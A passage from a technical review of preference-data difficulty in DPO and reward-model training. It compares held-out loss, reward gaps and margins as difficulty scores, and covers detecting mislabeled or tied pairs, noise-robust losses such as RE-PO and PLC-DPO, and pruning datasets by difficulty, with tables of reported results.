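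Those correlations are good evidence that held-out loss can replace the learned step, at least when both are averaged over several runs. They are weaker evidence of what the two scores measure, because both come from the same kind of margin. The consistent order across runs is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Wrong labels are the same in every run, so they can contribute to a consistent order. Response length is also the same in every run, and it can affect the ranking because the standard margin is a sum of changes over every token. Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs tended to have longer responses, and the 10% of pairs that Qi and colleagues selected as hardest were about 7% longer than average.

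The evidence on whether one model's ranking applies to another is mixed:

- Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the margins of a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.
- Qi and colleagues selected pairs with three different scoring models and got similar results after training. They concluded that the rankings agree, but they didn't compare the rankings, and different sets of pairs can be equally useful.
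- Gao and colleagues found that pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one. However, they counted 81% of all pairs as easy for their 14-billion-parameter model, so most pairs in any group would have met that standard.
- When Gao and colleagues ordered a 7-billion-parameter model's training data by a 3-billion-parameter model's scores, it did slightly worse than with its own scores.
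- For Xiao and colleagues' prompt scores, the rank correlation between two models was about 0.68. The models' hardest quarters shared more than 9,000 prompts, or roughly 60%, compared with 25% by chance.

A smaller or older model can therefore give a useful first ranking, but part of a pair's difficulty is specific to the model being trained.

Judges' scores are a much worse substitute. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between external reward gaps and implicit reward margins on four datasets, and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external gaps. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by held-out loss, then compared their gaps in reward model scores and GPT-4 ratings. Difficult pairs had somewhat smaller gaps, but the three groups overlapped so much that the gap poorly predicted an individual pair's held-out loss.

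### Held-out pairs and trained-on pairs

It also matters whether the model has trained on the pair it is scoring. Deng and colleagues selected pairs with very positive, near-zero and very negative margins, then trained a model on each group separately. The loss fell equally quickly for the positive and negative groups, but leveled off at a higher value for the near-zero group.

Pairs with very negative margins are the hardest by held-out loss, yet the model learned them easily once it trained on them, probably because they are consistent with one another. If most of a group's chosen responses are worse in the same way, the model can learn to prefer that kind of response. Near ties may have no consistent difference to learn. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would learn the negative pairs in a mixed dataset, where other pairs would teach the opposite preference.

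A mislabeled pair may have a low loss at the end of an ordinary training run, and so be classified as easy, because the model has memorized it. Held-out loss avoids this problem because it measures how well a model trained on other pairs in the dataset predicts the pair's label.

### What a high score can mean

With a single model, a pair's held-out loss is above 0.69 only if its margin is negative, which means training on other pairs moved the model toward the rejected response. A loss close to 0.69 means the other pairs had almost no effect either way. The loss helps narrow down why a pair is hard, but doesn't fully explain it.

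A wrong label often produces a clearly negative margin. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called, according to a film summary, and tells the model to write "No answer" if the summary doesn't include the answer. It doesn't, but the reward model that labeled the data preferred a response that gave one. The external reward gap of +6.2 would make this an easy pair, but the language model's own margin was −5.5.

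The margin is more likely to be small when the two responses are nearly tied. In another example, a user proposes a sentence game, and both responses accept and ask for the first sentence. The external gap was 0.7, and the language model slightly favored the rejected response, by 0.8.

The margin can also be near zero because the topic is unusual and few other pairs are relevant to it, or because the model can't make the required distinction. If the wrong answer looks more polished, the margin may be negative, as it would be if the pair were mislabeled.

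Gao and colleagues read examples from three levels of difficulty in a dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla, scored with Mistral-7B. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response was plain and the rejected one was in the voice of an excitable character who giggles and bounces. Pairs at the 60th percentile had correct labels but involved skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The researchers judged two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabeled. In one, a multiple-choice question, the chosen response gushed about the World Cup without selecting an option, and the rejected response was the correct option. A model that had learned from the other pairs to avoid gushing would prefer the rejected response, contrary to the label.

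### Testing the explanations

Gao and colleagues also tested several explanations by retraining Mistral-7B on the Argilla data. When they ordered the pairs from easy to hard, the model's win rate fell once training reached the hard ones. They then tested whether any of three changes would prevent the drop.

They first flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. The win rate still fell, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. This is good evidence against the idea that nearly all of those pairs were mislabeled, but it can't show that none were. Suppose 30% of the roughly 2,800 flipped pairs had wrong labels. Flipping would correct 840 labels and spoil 1,960 others, leaving the group with more errors than before. If the errors are concentrated among the very hardest pairs, as the examples suggest, flipping only the top 1% or 5% would be a better test.

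They also tried a more selective version on UltraFeedback, flipping only the labels that a reward model identified as wrong. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. The gains may be small because few labels were wrong, or because the reward model missed many of the errors. In the Zulu example, a reward model had caused the error.

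Next, Gao and colleagues mixed some randomly chosen pairs into every batch, so that the model kept seeing easy pairs throughout training. This didn't help either, so the drop is unlikely to have come from a sudden change in the data that made the model forget what it had learned earlier. Unusual content could still make individual pairs hard, and the researchers noticed such content among the hardest examples.

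Finally, they tried higher and lower learning rates, but neither change prevented or delayed the drop. This rules out a badly chosen learning rate as the cause, but not a problem with the DPO loss itself. Pang and colleagues report that pairs with small rating gaps can help with supervised fine-tuning even when they hurt DPO, though a small rating gap is a different kind of difficulty.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They found that larger models can use a larger share of the data, which supports this conclusion. But they ran the three tests on one model and one small dataset, which they describe as higher quality than UltraFeedback. Wrong labels could explain more of the difficulty in a noisier dataset.

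### Four pairs on which the scores disagree

Each of the invented pairs below is hard for a different reason. A pair is harder if its rating gap, external reward gap or mean reward is lower, or if its held-out loss is higher.

| Pair | Rating gap | External reward gap | Held-out loss | Mean reward for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: A simple factual question, with a long wrong answer chosen over a short correct one | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.70 | 9 |
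| E: Two equally good recipes, of which the chosen one has bold headings, like most chosen responses in the dataset | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 8 |
| F: A correct translation into a language that is rare in the dataset, chosen over nonsense | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.64 | −4 |
| G: Two proofs, of which the rejected one has a subtle error | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.04 | 1 |

The hardest pair is E by rating gap, G by external reward gap, D by held-out loss and F by mean reward. Removing the hardest pair would remove the mislabeled pair, D, only if difficulty were measured by held-out loss, which also ranks the near tie as the easiest of the four.

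## Finding and treating mislabeled and ambiguous pairs

A difficulty score alone can't show whether a pair is hard because its label is wrong. Researchers can test whether a score detects wrong labels by deliberately adding some to a dataset and checking whether the score identifies them. Min and colleagues tested their influence scores for reward models this way on helpfulness pairs from Anthropic-HH.

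### Finding planted errors

To imitate a labeler who likes long answers, the researchers took a random 20% of 15,000 pairs and made the longer response the chosen one wherever it wasn't already. This changed 6.56% of all the labels. In another 15,000 pairs, they imitated a labeler who likes flattery and agreement. Two language models rated how sycophantic each response was, and they used the ratings to change 4.17% of the labels in favor of the more sycophantic response.

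They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set and estimated every pair's influence on a validation loss. In every validation pair, the chosen response was the shorter one for the length test and the less sycophantic one for the sycophancy test. Training on a planted error should raise this loss, so the pairs with the highest influence are the most suspect.

The table shows how well four scores separated the planted errors from the other pairs. AUC is the chance that a random planted error ranks as more suspect than a random other pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

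| Score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty between the two responses | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation pairs' activations | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Confidence here is $\sigma$ of the reward model's margin, so ranking pairs by low confidence is the same as ranking them by difficulty. Ranking by difficulty was much less reliable at finding the planted errors than ranking by influence. The comparison somewhat favors influence, because the reward model had made four passes over the data and could have memorized wrong labels. Ranking by held-out loss might have worked better. Influence also benefited from validation pairs selected to expose the bias.

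Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful response, after showing them three examples without the bias. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores' detection rate for length was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's and 25.6% higher than Gemini's, and for sycophancy it was 14.8% and 11.9% higher. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both models are from 2024, so a current one might do better.

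An AUC of 0.8 still means many false alarms when errors are rare. Catching 80% of the planted length errors would require flagging about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only about one in seven of those would be a planted error. For sycophancy, the share would be about one in sixteen. Some of the other flagged pairs may already have been mislabeled, but most probably weren't.

The results also depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues switched to pairs with a longer chosen response, the AUC for length was 0.202, so most of the planted errors ranked among the least suspect pairs. When they used 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620, hardly better than difficulty alone. Those pairs did have a shorter chosen response, but their prompts came from ChatGPT users and their responses from a newer model. The small sample probably wasn't the problem, since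 about 50 pairs from Anthropic-HH were enough for nearly full accuracy.

### Wrong labels in the original data

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues also scored the unaltered labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones. For each pair, they picked the more helpful and honest response or called a tie, without seeing the original label.

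| Pairs | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The scores found real errors, although the improvement over a random sample was much smaller for sycophancy. The pairs for that test came from a later part of Anthropic-HH, where a third of the random pairs counted as mislabeled. "Mislabeled" only means these judges disagreed with the original crowdworker. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers too, so some of the 47 may be differences of opinion.

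### Whether to flip, remove or keep

In the length test, 47 of the 100 suspect pairs were mislabeled and 38 were labeled correctly, which doesn't settle how to treat them. Flipping all 100 would correct the 47 wrong labels but spoil the 38 correct ones, while removing them all would lose the 38 good pairs along with the mislabeled ones.

Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does. Suppose a correct label does one unit of good and a wrong one does $h$ units of harm, and ignore the ties. The total contribution of the 100 pairs is then

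$$\text{keep: } 38 - 47h, \qquad \text{remove: } 0, \qquad \text{flip: } 47 - 38h.$$

If $h = 1$, flipping is best, with a total of +9, and keeping is worst, with −9. Removal is best if $h$ is above 47/38 (about 1.24). For the sycophancy pairs, the threshold is 1.53. In DPO, $h$ is probably above 1, because mislabeled pairs tend to have low margins and therefore large gradient weights.

Reading 100 pairs takes a person a few hours at most and works better than all three options, because the reader can correct the 47 wrong labels, keep the 38 right ones and mark the ties. Automatic treatment only makes sense for lists too long to read, and wrong labels become rarer further down the list. Flipping the random 100 from the length test would correct 13 labels but make 69 right ones wrong, and Gao and colleagues' flipping test may have failed for the same reason. Goodfire's label swap in OLMo 2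 worked better than removal, but Goodfire was trying to reduce one behavior, not correct labels.

To test flipping, Min and colleagues took the training data with planted errors, flipped the labels of the most suspect pairs, and retrained the reward models. They flipped up to 1.5 times as many labels as they had planted errors. In the length test, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs with a shorter chosen response, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on those with a longer one. Overall accuracy rose from 47% to 49%. Even the reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored only 49%, no better than chance. The flips evidently taught the reward model to prefer shorter responses, but probably taught it little about quality.

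The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the unaltered labels. However, the validation set had only 321 pairs, and about half of them had also been used to choose which labels to flip.

It may also be possible to correct the labeler. In a simulation with 8,218 HelpSteer2 pairs, Min and colleagues scored responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated novice and a simulated expert used different weights and agreed on 73% of the pairs. Adjusting the novice's weights using influence on 432 expert-labeled pairs raised this agreement by 15.8%. Both labelers were formulas, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could learn this way.

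### Losses that allow for wrong labels

When a dataset is too large to review, developers can keep every pair and change the loss to allow for errors. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show what random errors do to ordinary DPO. If a share $\eta$ of judges would prefer the first response to the second, the margin that minimizes the loss is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. Flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon$ changes the share in the data to

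$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta).$$

For $\eta = 0.95$, the best margin is 2.94. With 15% of labels flipped ($\varepsilon = 0.15$), $q$ is 0.815 and the best margin falls to 1.48. Random flips never change the sign of the margin as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so they weaken what the model learns without reversing it, at least when there is enough data that the model can't memorize individual labels.

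Label smoothing assumes that each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and mixes in some of the opposite loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Differentiating with respect to $m$ and using $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$ gives the weight with which the pair pushes toward its label (times $\beta$, as before):

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon.$$

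The other approach is the noise-corrected loss, known as rDPO. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe it as an unbiased estimate of the true loss that requires a known noise rate. Averaged over the random flips, in other words, it should equal the DPO loss on the correct labels. Subtracting some of the opposite loss and rescaling achieves this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

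To check, replace $m$ by $-m$ to get the loss for a flipped label, then add the two versions in proportions $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The $\log\sigma(-m)$ terms cancel and $-\log\sigma(m)$ remains. The weight is now

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, smoothing subtracts 0.15 from every pair's weight, and noise correction adds 0.21. The last column of the table shows the effect on a hypothetical set of 100 pairs that all concern the same preference, 15 of which have flipped labels. The model already favors the right answer by a margin of 2, so the flipped pairs have a margin of −2.

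| Loss | Weight at margin 2 | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin −2 | Net push toward the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −3.1 |
| Label smoothing | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.73 | −13.6 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.10 | +11.9 |

Under ordinary DPO, the 15 wrong labels outweigh the 85 right ones at this point, and the margin falls. Label smoothing lowers it even more, because it also keeps the model from becoming too confident on correct pairs. Noise correction gives a push of +11.9, exactly what 100 correct labels would give under DPO.

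Neither loss singles out suspicious pairs. The weights at margins 2 and −2 differ by 0.76 in every row, so a pair's difficulty affects its weight just as much as in ordinary DPO. With noise correction, unlike smoothing, the weight never falls below 0.21, however large the margin becomes, so a wrong label keeps influencing the model even after the model has memorized it. Rafailov and colleagues' model that repeated "when" was trained with a loss whose weight didn't decline at all.

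### Giving each pair its own weight

A more selective method gives each pair a weight of its own. Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, estimates the probability that a label is right by combining the model's current margin with the labeler's estimated reliability $r$:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(m + \log\tfrac{r}{1-r}\right).$$

It then applies label smoothing with $1-w$ in place of the fixed $\varepsilon$, so the pair's weight is $w - \sigma(m)$. For a reliability $r$ of 85%, the weights at margins of 2, 0, −2 and −4 are 0.10, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.08. If $r$ is above one half, $w$ is always greater than $\sigma(m)$, so the push toward the given label can shrink but never reverses. The formula therefore doesn't support Cao and colleagues' claim that training reverses direction for a label that is probably wrong.

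Qu and colleagues instead train a small network to choose the weights. Its inputs are a pair's implicit reward margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. They assume that no correct labels are available for training, so they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the network to choose weights that make the language model prefer the same response for both versions of the prompt.

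They compared these methods on Llama-2-7B, using Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic-HH with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 judged each method's responses to 800 prompts against those of a DPO model. A score above 1 means the method won more often than it lost.

| Method | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 30% | TL;DR 40% | HH 20% | HH 30% | HH 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
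| Noise-corrected | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| Learned weight | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Label smoothing always did worse than ordinary DPO, and noise correction always did better, as the calculation above suggests. More surprisingly, the method in the third row, which multiplies each pair's loss by $\sigma(m)$, does nearly as well as the learned weights in most columns without needing a noise rate or an extra network. It changes the gradient weights at margins 2, 0 and −2 to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10, so the hardest pairs no longer get the most weight.

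With 20% of the TL;DR labels flipped, the learned weights averaged 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for the rest, so the network could tell them apart. With 40% of the Anthropic-HH labels flipped, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, so it could hardly separate them.

The methods rank differently without planted errors. Cao and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback prompts without changing the labels, then measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

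| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Noise-corrected | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Noise correction was now slightly worse than DPO on one model and clearly worse on the other. It requires a known error rate and random errors, neither of which is likely in real data. RE-PO did best, but its 7-point gain for Mistral depends on a starting reliability of 0.9. With starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55, the win rate was about 31% and the gain was less than half as large.

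### Clean, flipped or tied

Some methods go further and reverse labels during training. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right (clean), it is wrong (flip), or neither response is clearly better (tie). The method works in four steps:

1. Compute the pair's margin, subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their standard deviation.
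2. Turn the result into three weights that add up to 1. A high value favors clean, a low value favors flip, and a value near zero raises the weight on tie.
3. Combine three losses in those proportions. Clean uses the DPO loss and flip uses the DPO loss with the label reversed. Tie uses a loss that pushes the margin toward zero from either side.
4. Mix the result with ordinary DPO. The mixture is pure DPO for the first 7% of training, and later depends on how strongly one of the three weights dominates.

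This takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes the margins. But the first step makes the flip weight relative to the average margin. If the average is 3, a pair with a margin of 1 can get a large flip weight even though the model ranks its two responses in the labeled order.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, mostly using a reward model as the judge. Its average win rate was 60.5%, ahead of 55.5% for the next best method, which they call rDPO. (The paper they cite for this baseline is about controlling response length, so it may not be the noise-corrected loss.) The average hides large differences between datasets:

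| Dataset | PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 74.3% |
| Nectar | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix | 50.2% |

HH-Golden replaces the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH with better ones, so it should contain few wrong labels. The large gain there probably has little to do with correcting errors. The gain might instead come from limiting how far the model moves on each pair.

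The tests with planted errors are better evidence that PLC-DPO corrects mislabeled pairs. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose to 72.3% on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix. ROPO, which filters out uncertain pairs and reduces the weight of others, reached 69.3% and 68.7%, so reversing labels added little beyond filtering. PLC-DPO's advantage is that it did no harm on the unaltered Nectar data, where ROPO's win rate was only 25.9%.

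In an ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the flip option lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it to 57.6%. Removing the delay and the mixing with DPO lowered it the most, to 48.9%. The averages cover only the four benchmarks with the clearest trends.

PLC-DPO's flip weight detected random errors moderately well, with an AUC of 0.731 when 20% of labels were flipped. It did much worse when Cho and colleagues planted the errors in hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the AUC was 0.293, well below chance, and flip was the most heavily weighted option for 26% of all pairs. This may be because the model already preferred the response originally labeled as worse in many hard pairs, so flipping those labels made them match the model's preference.

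These methods all share a weakness because they use the model's own margin to decide which labels to discount. The margin can reveal an isolated error that contradicts the rest of the data. But if thousands of labels are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error, its margins on those pairs become positive, and the methods treat the labels as correct. The poem pair may be such a case, because OLMo 2 had learned to comply with certain harmful requests, so its margin on a pair that rewards compliance could well be high. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the training data, such as Min and colleagues' validation pairs.

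### Ties and disagreements between people

A tied pair has no correct label, so flipping its label is as arbitrary as keeping it. In Min and colleagues' survey, the random samples contained 18 and 8 ties per hundred pairs. Many datasets require a winner for every comparison, which can hide ties.

A tie also differs from a real disagreement, in which some people clearly prefer one response and others clearly prefer the other. In MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, the labelers were unanimous on 4,413 pairs, split on 4,774, and most often called a tie on 1,274. If half of a group prefers each response, the margin that minimizes the loss is zero, just as for a tie. But unlike in a tie, either response would leave some people dissatisfied.

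In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, on generated dialogues about global issues. The preferences in these dialogues matched the spread of opinion in a particular country. During training, margins rose on pairs that reflected the majority opinion, but were negative and kept falling on pairs that reflected the least common one.

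Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of people prefer the first response, the best margin is 0.85 for their pairs and −0.85 for the other 30%. A difficulty score would therefore rank the minority's pairs among the hardest in the dataset, and PLC-DPO could reverse their labels. Yao and colleagues instead train the model to predict an opinion first, with probabilities that match the group, and then to prefer responses that express that opinion. Their method brought the model's spread of opinions closer to the group's, while DPO moved it further away.

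RE-PO's reliability estimates have a related problem, because a labeler with careful but unusual judgments would appear unreliable. A labeler's estimated reliability is the average of $w$ over their labels, which depends on how often the model agrees with them. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues estimated a separate reliability for each of 227 labelers, which raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. But a higher win rate with an AI judge wouldn't reveal that the model had learned to ignore careful labelers with unusual judgments.

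Houliston and colleagues adjust for ambiguity using outside estimates of how uncertain each response's reward is. Their simplest version adds the chosen response's uncertainty to the margin and subtracts the rejected response's. These adjustments cancel if both responses are equally uncertain, as they often will be in an ambiguous pair. Their preferred version multiplies each implicit reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. For two equally uncertain responses, this is the same as using a larger $\beta$, so the first update is stronger than in ordinary DPO, but later updates weaken sooner. The preferred version outperformed DPO on Anthropic-HH, though only with GPT-2 Medium, a very small model.

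### Training on ties

Forcing a judge to pick a winner between equally good responses can teach the model to prefer something irrelevant. In the invented pair E, two recipes are equally good, but the chosen one has bold headings. Training on this pair mainly strengthens the preference for bold headings, or for whatever else distinguishes the responses. These effects tend to cancel out if judges break ties at random, but a judge who has little besides style to base the choice on is likely to favor the same style repeatedly.

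Leaving ties out of the data avoids this but discards useful information. Suppose most of the better responses in a dataset have bold headings. A model trained only on pairs with a clear winner can then learn to favor bold headings as well as better content. A tied pair in which only one response has bold headings is evidence that the headings shouldn't matter.

To use this evidence with the ordinary DPO loss, developers can include each tied pair twice, once with each label. If the model favors the bold version by a margin of 2, the copy that prefers bold has a weight of 0.12 and the copy that prefers plain text has a weight of 0.88. The average effect is a push of 0.38 toward plain text:

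$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-m) = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The push disappears when the margin is zero. The procedure corrects for any irrelevant feature that differs between the responses, so the developers don't need to know that bold headings are the problem. But they must be right that the responses are equally good. If the plain recipe leaves out an ingredient, the procedure teaches the model to ignore the omission.

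Cho and colleagues tested how PLC-DPO, RE-PO and DPO handle ties by replacing up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal ratings. They labeled these tied pairs at random, then trained with each method on each version of the data.

| Share of tied pairs | PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO | RE-PO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% | 46.8% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 44.9% |
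| 20% | 64.4% | 51.3% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 51.6% |

PLC-DPO's growing lead is good evidence that treating ties as ties is better than training on their arbitrary labels. But Cho and colleagues didn't test here whether including ties is better than leaving them out.

The tie option may not account for most of the benefit. A PLC-DPO model trained on the original data and applied to the version with 30% ties assigned an average tie weight of 0.094 to the tied pairs and 0.084 to the others. On MultiPref, the average was 0.100 for pairs that most labelers called a tie and 0.081 for unanimous ones. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. With 5% tied pairs in training, the gap between the clean and flip weights was 4.5 times smaller on those pairs than it would otherwise have been. Nearly equal clean and flip weights have much the same effect as including a pair twice with opposite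 labels, so the method may handle ties mostly by weighting the two labels about equally.

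## Pruning a preference dataset by difficulty

Developers can prune a preference dataset instead of correcting doubtful labels or changing the loss. They rank the pairs by difficulty, remove some and train on the rest. This shortens training, and nobody has to decide which response in a doubtful pair is better. Researchers disagree about which pairs to remove. Several groups got better models by keeping the easiest pairs, but one group did so by keeping the hardest.

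### Experiments that favor easy pairs

In Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues rank the pairs in UltraFeedback by held-out loss, keep the easiest half and train on it from easy to hard. The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where each model's responses are judged against GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% |
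| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO on all pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The raw win rates rose by 16.4 and 9.8 percentage points, but the figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gain. In a more controlled experiment, Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and used it for every version. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on the smaller Argilla dataset, with three seeds each, and used a reward model to judge the responses. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, training on only the easy pairs worked better than training on all of them. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out hard pairs, not from the order.

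The best share of the data to keep grew with model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, ordered from easy to hard, ten times each. They fitted a parabola to each model's win rate over the course of training, and it peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. The trend is plausible, but it comes from one small dataset and one model family.

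Pruning also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues say the score dropped because many of the hard pairs involve mathematics and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that was marked wrong. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

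Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, pruned the data for a reward model instead. They trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH, used it to score both responses in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps between the two scores, regardless of sign. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

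| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best large-gap subsets contained 40%, 60% and 50% of the data. Reporting the best of several sizes inflates the numbers in both subset columns, but large-gap subsets also did better than random ones of the same size in nearly every comparison. Pruning also worked for DPO, where Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 73.6% with the best large-gap subset and 66.8% with all the pairs.

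The reward models trained on pruned data were no more accurate on held-out pairs than those trained on random subsets. They were only more confident, as one would expect after training on pairs with large gaps. Larger reward differences also weaken the relative effect of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so some of the improvement may come from stronger reinforcement learning rather than a more accurate reward model.

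Deng and colleagues also measured win rates in their experiment with very positive, near-zero and very negative margins. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, Anthropic-HH and the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, once by implicit reward margin and once by external reward gap, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table gives the win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
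|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| External gap, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External gap, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External gap, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Both scores combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
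| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-zero pairs did worse than random ones in all six cases, and the most negative pairs did much worse. The most positive pairs beat random ones in only four of the six, so choosing easy pairs by a single score is risky. To combine the scores, Deng and colleagues turn each margin into a probability that the label is right, then compute

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

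If both probabilities are 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, so one low margin is enough to push a pair well down the ranking. Selecting pairs by the combined probability performed best or close to best on every dataset. In a larger test, Llama-3-8B trained on 10% of UltraFeedback had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 19.5% when the pairs were chosen by the combined ranking and 12.3% when they were chosen at random. Training on all the pairs gave 17.3%.

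Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues isolate the effect of difficulty in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026) by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as correct. Easier pairs, whose two responses have a larger gap in oracle score, gave better results than harder pairs for reward models, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The advantage was greatest for small base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

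### An experiment that favors hard pairs

Qi and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. They computed the margins with a published Llama-3 model, then used DPO to train a different model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The table shows the trained model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. Of the four datasets, SHP consists of human preferences and the other three are synthetic.

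| Dataset | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
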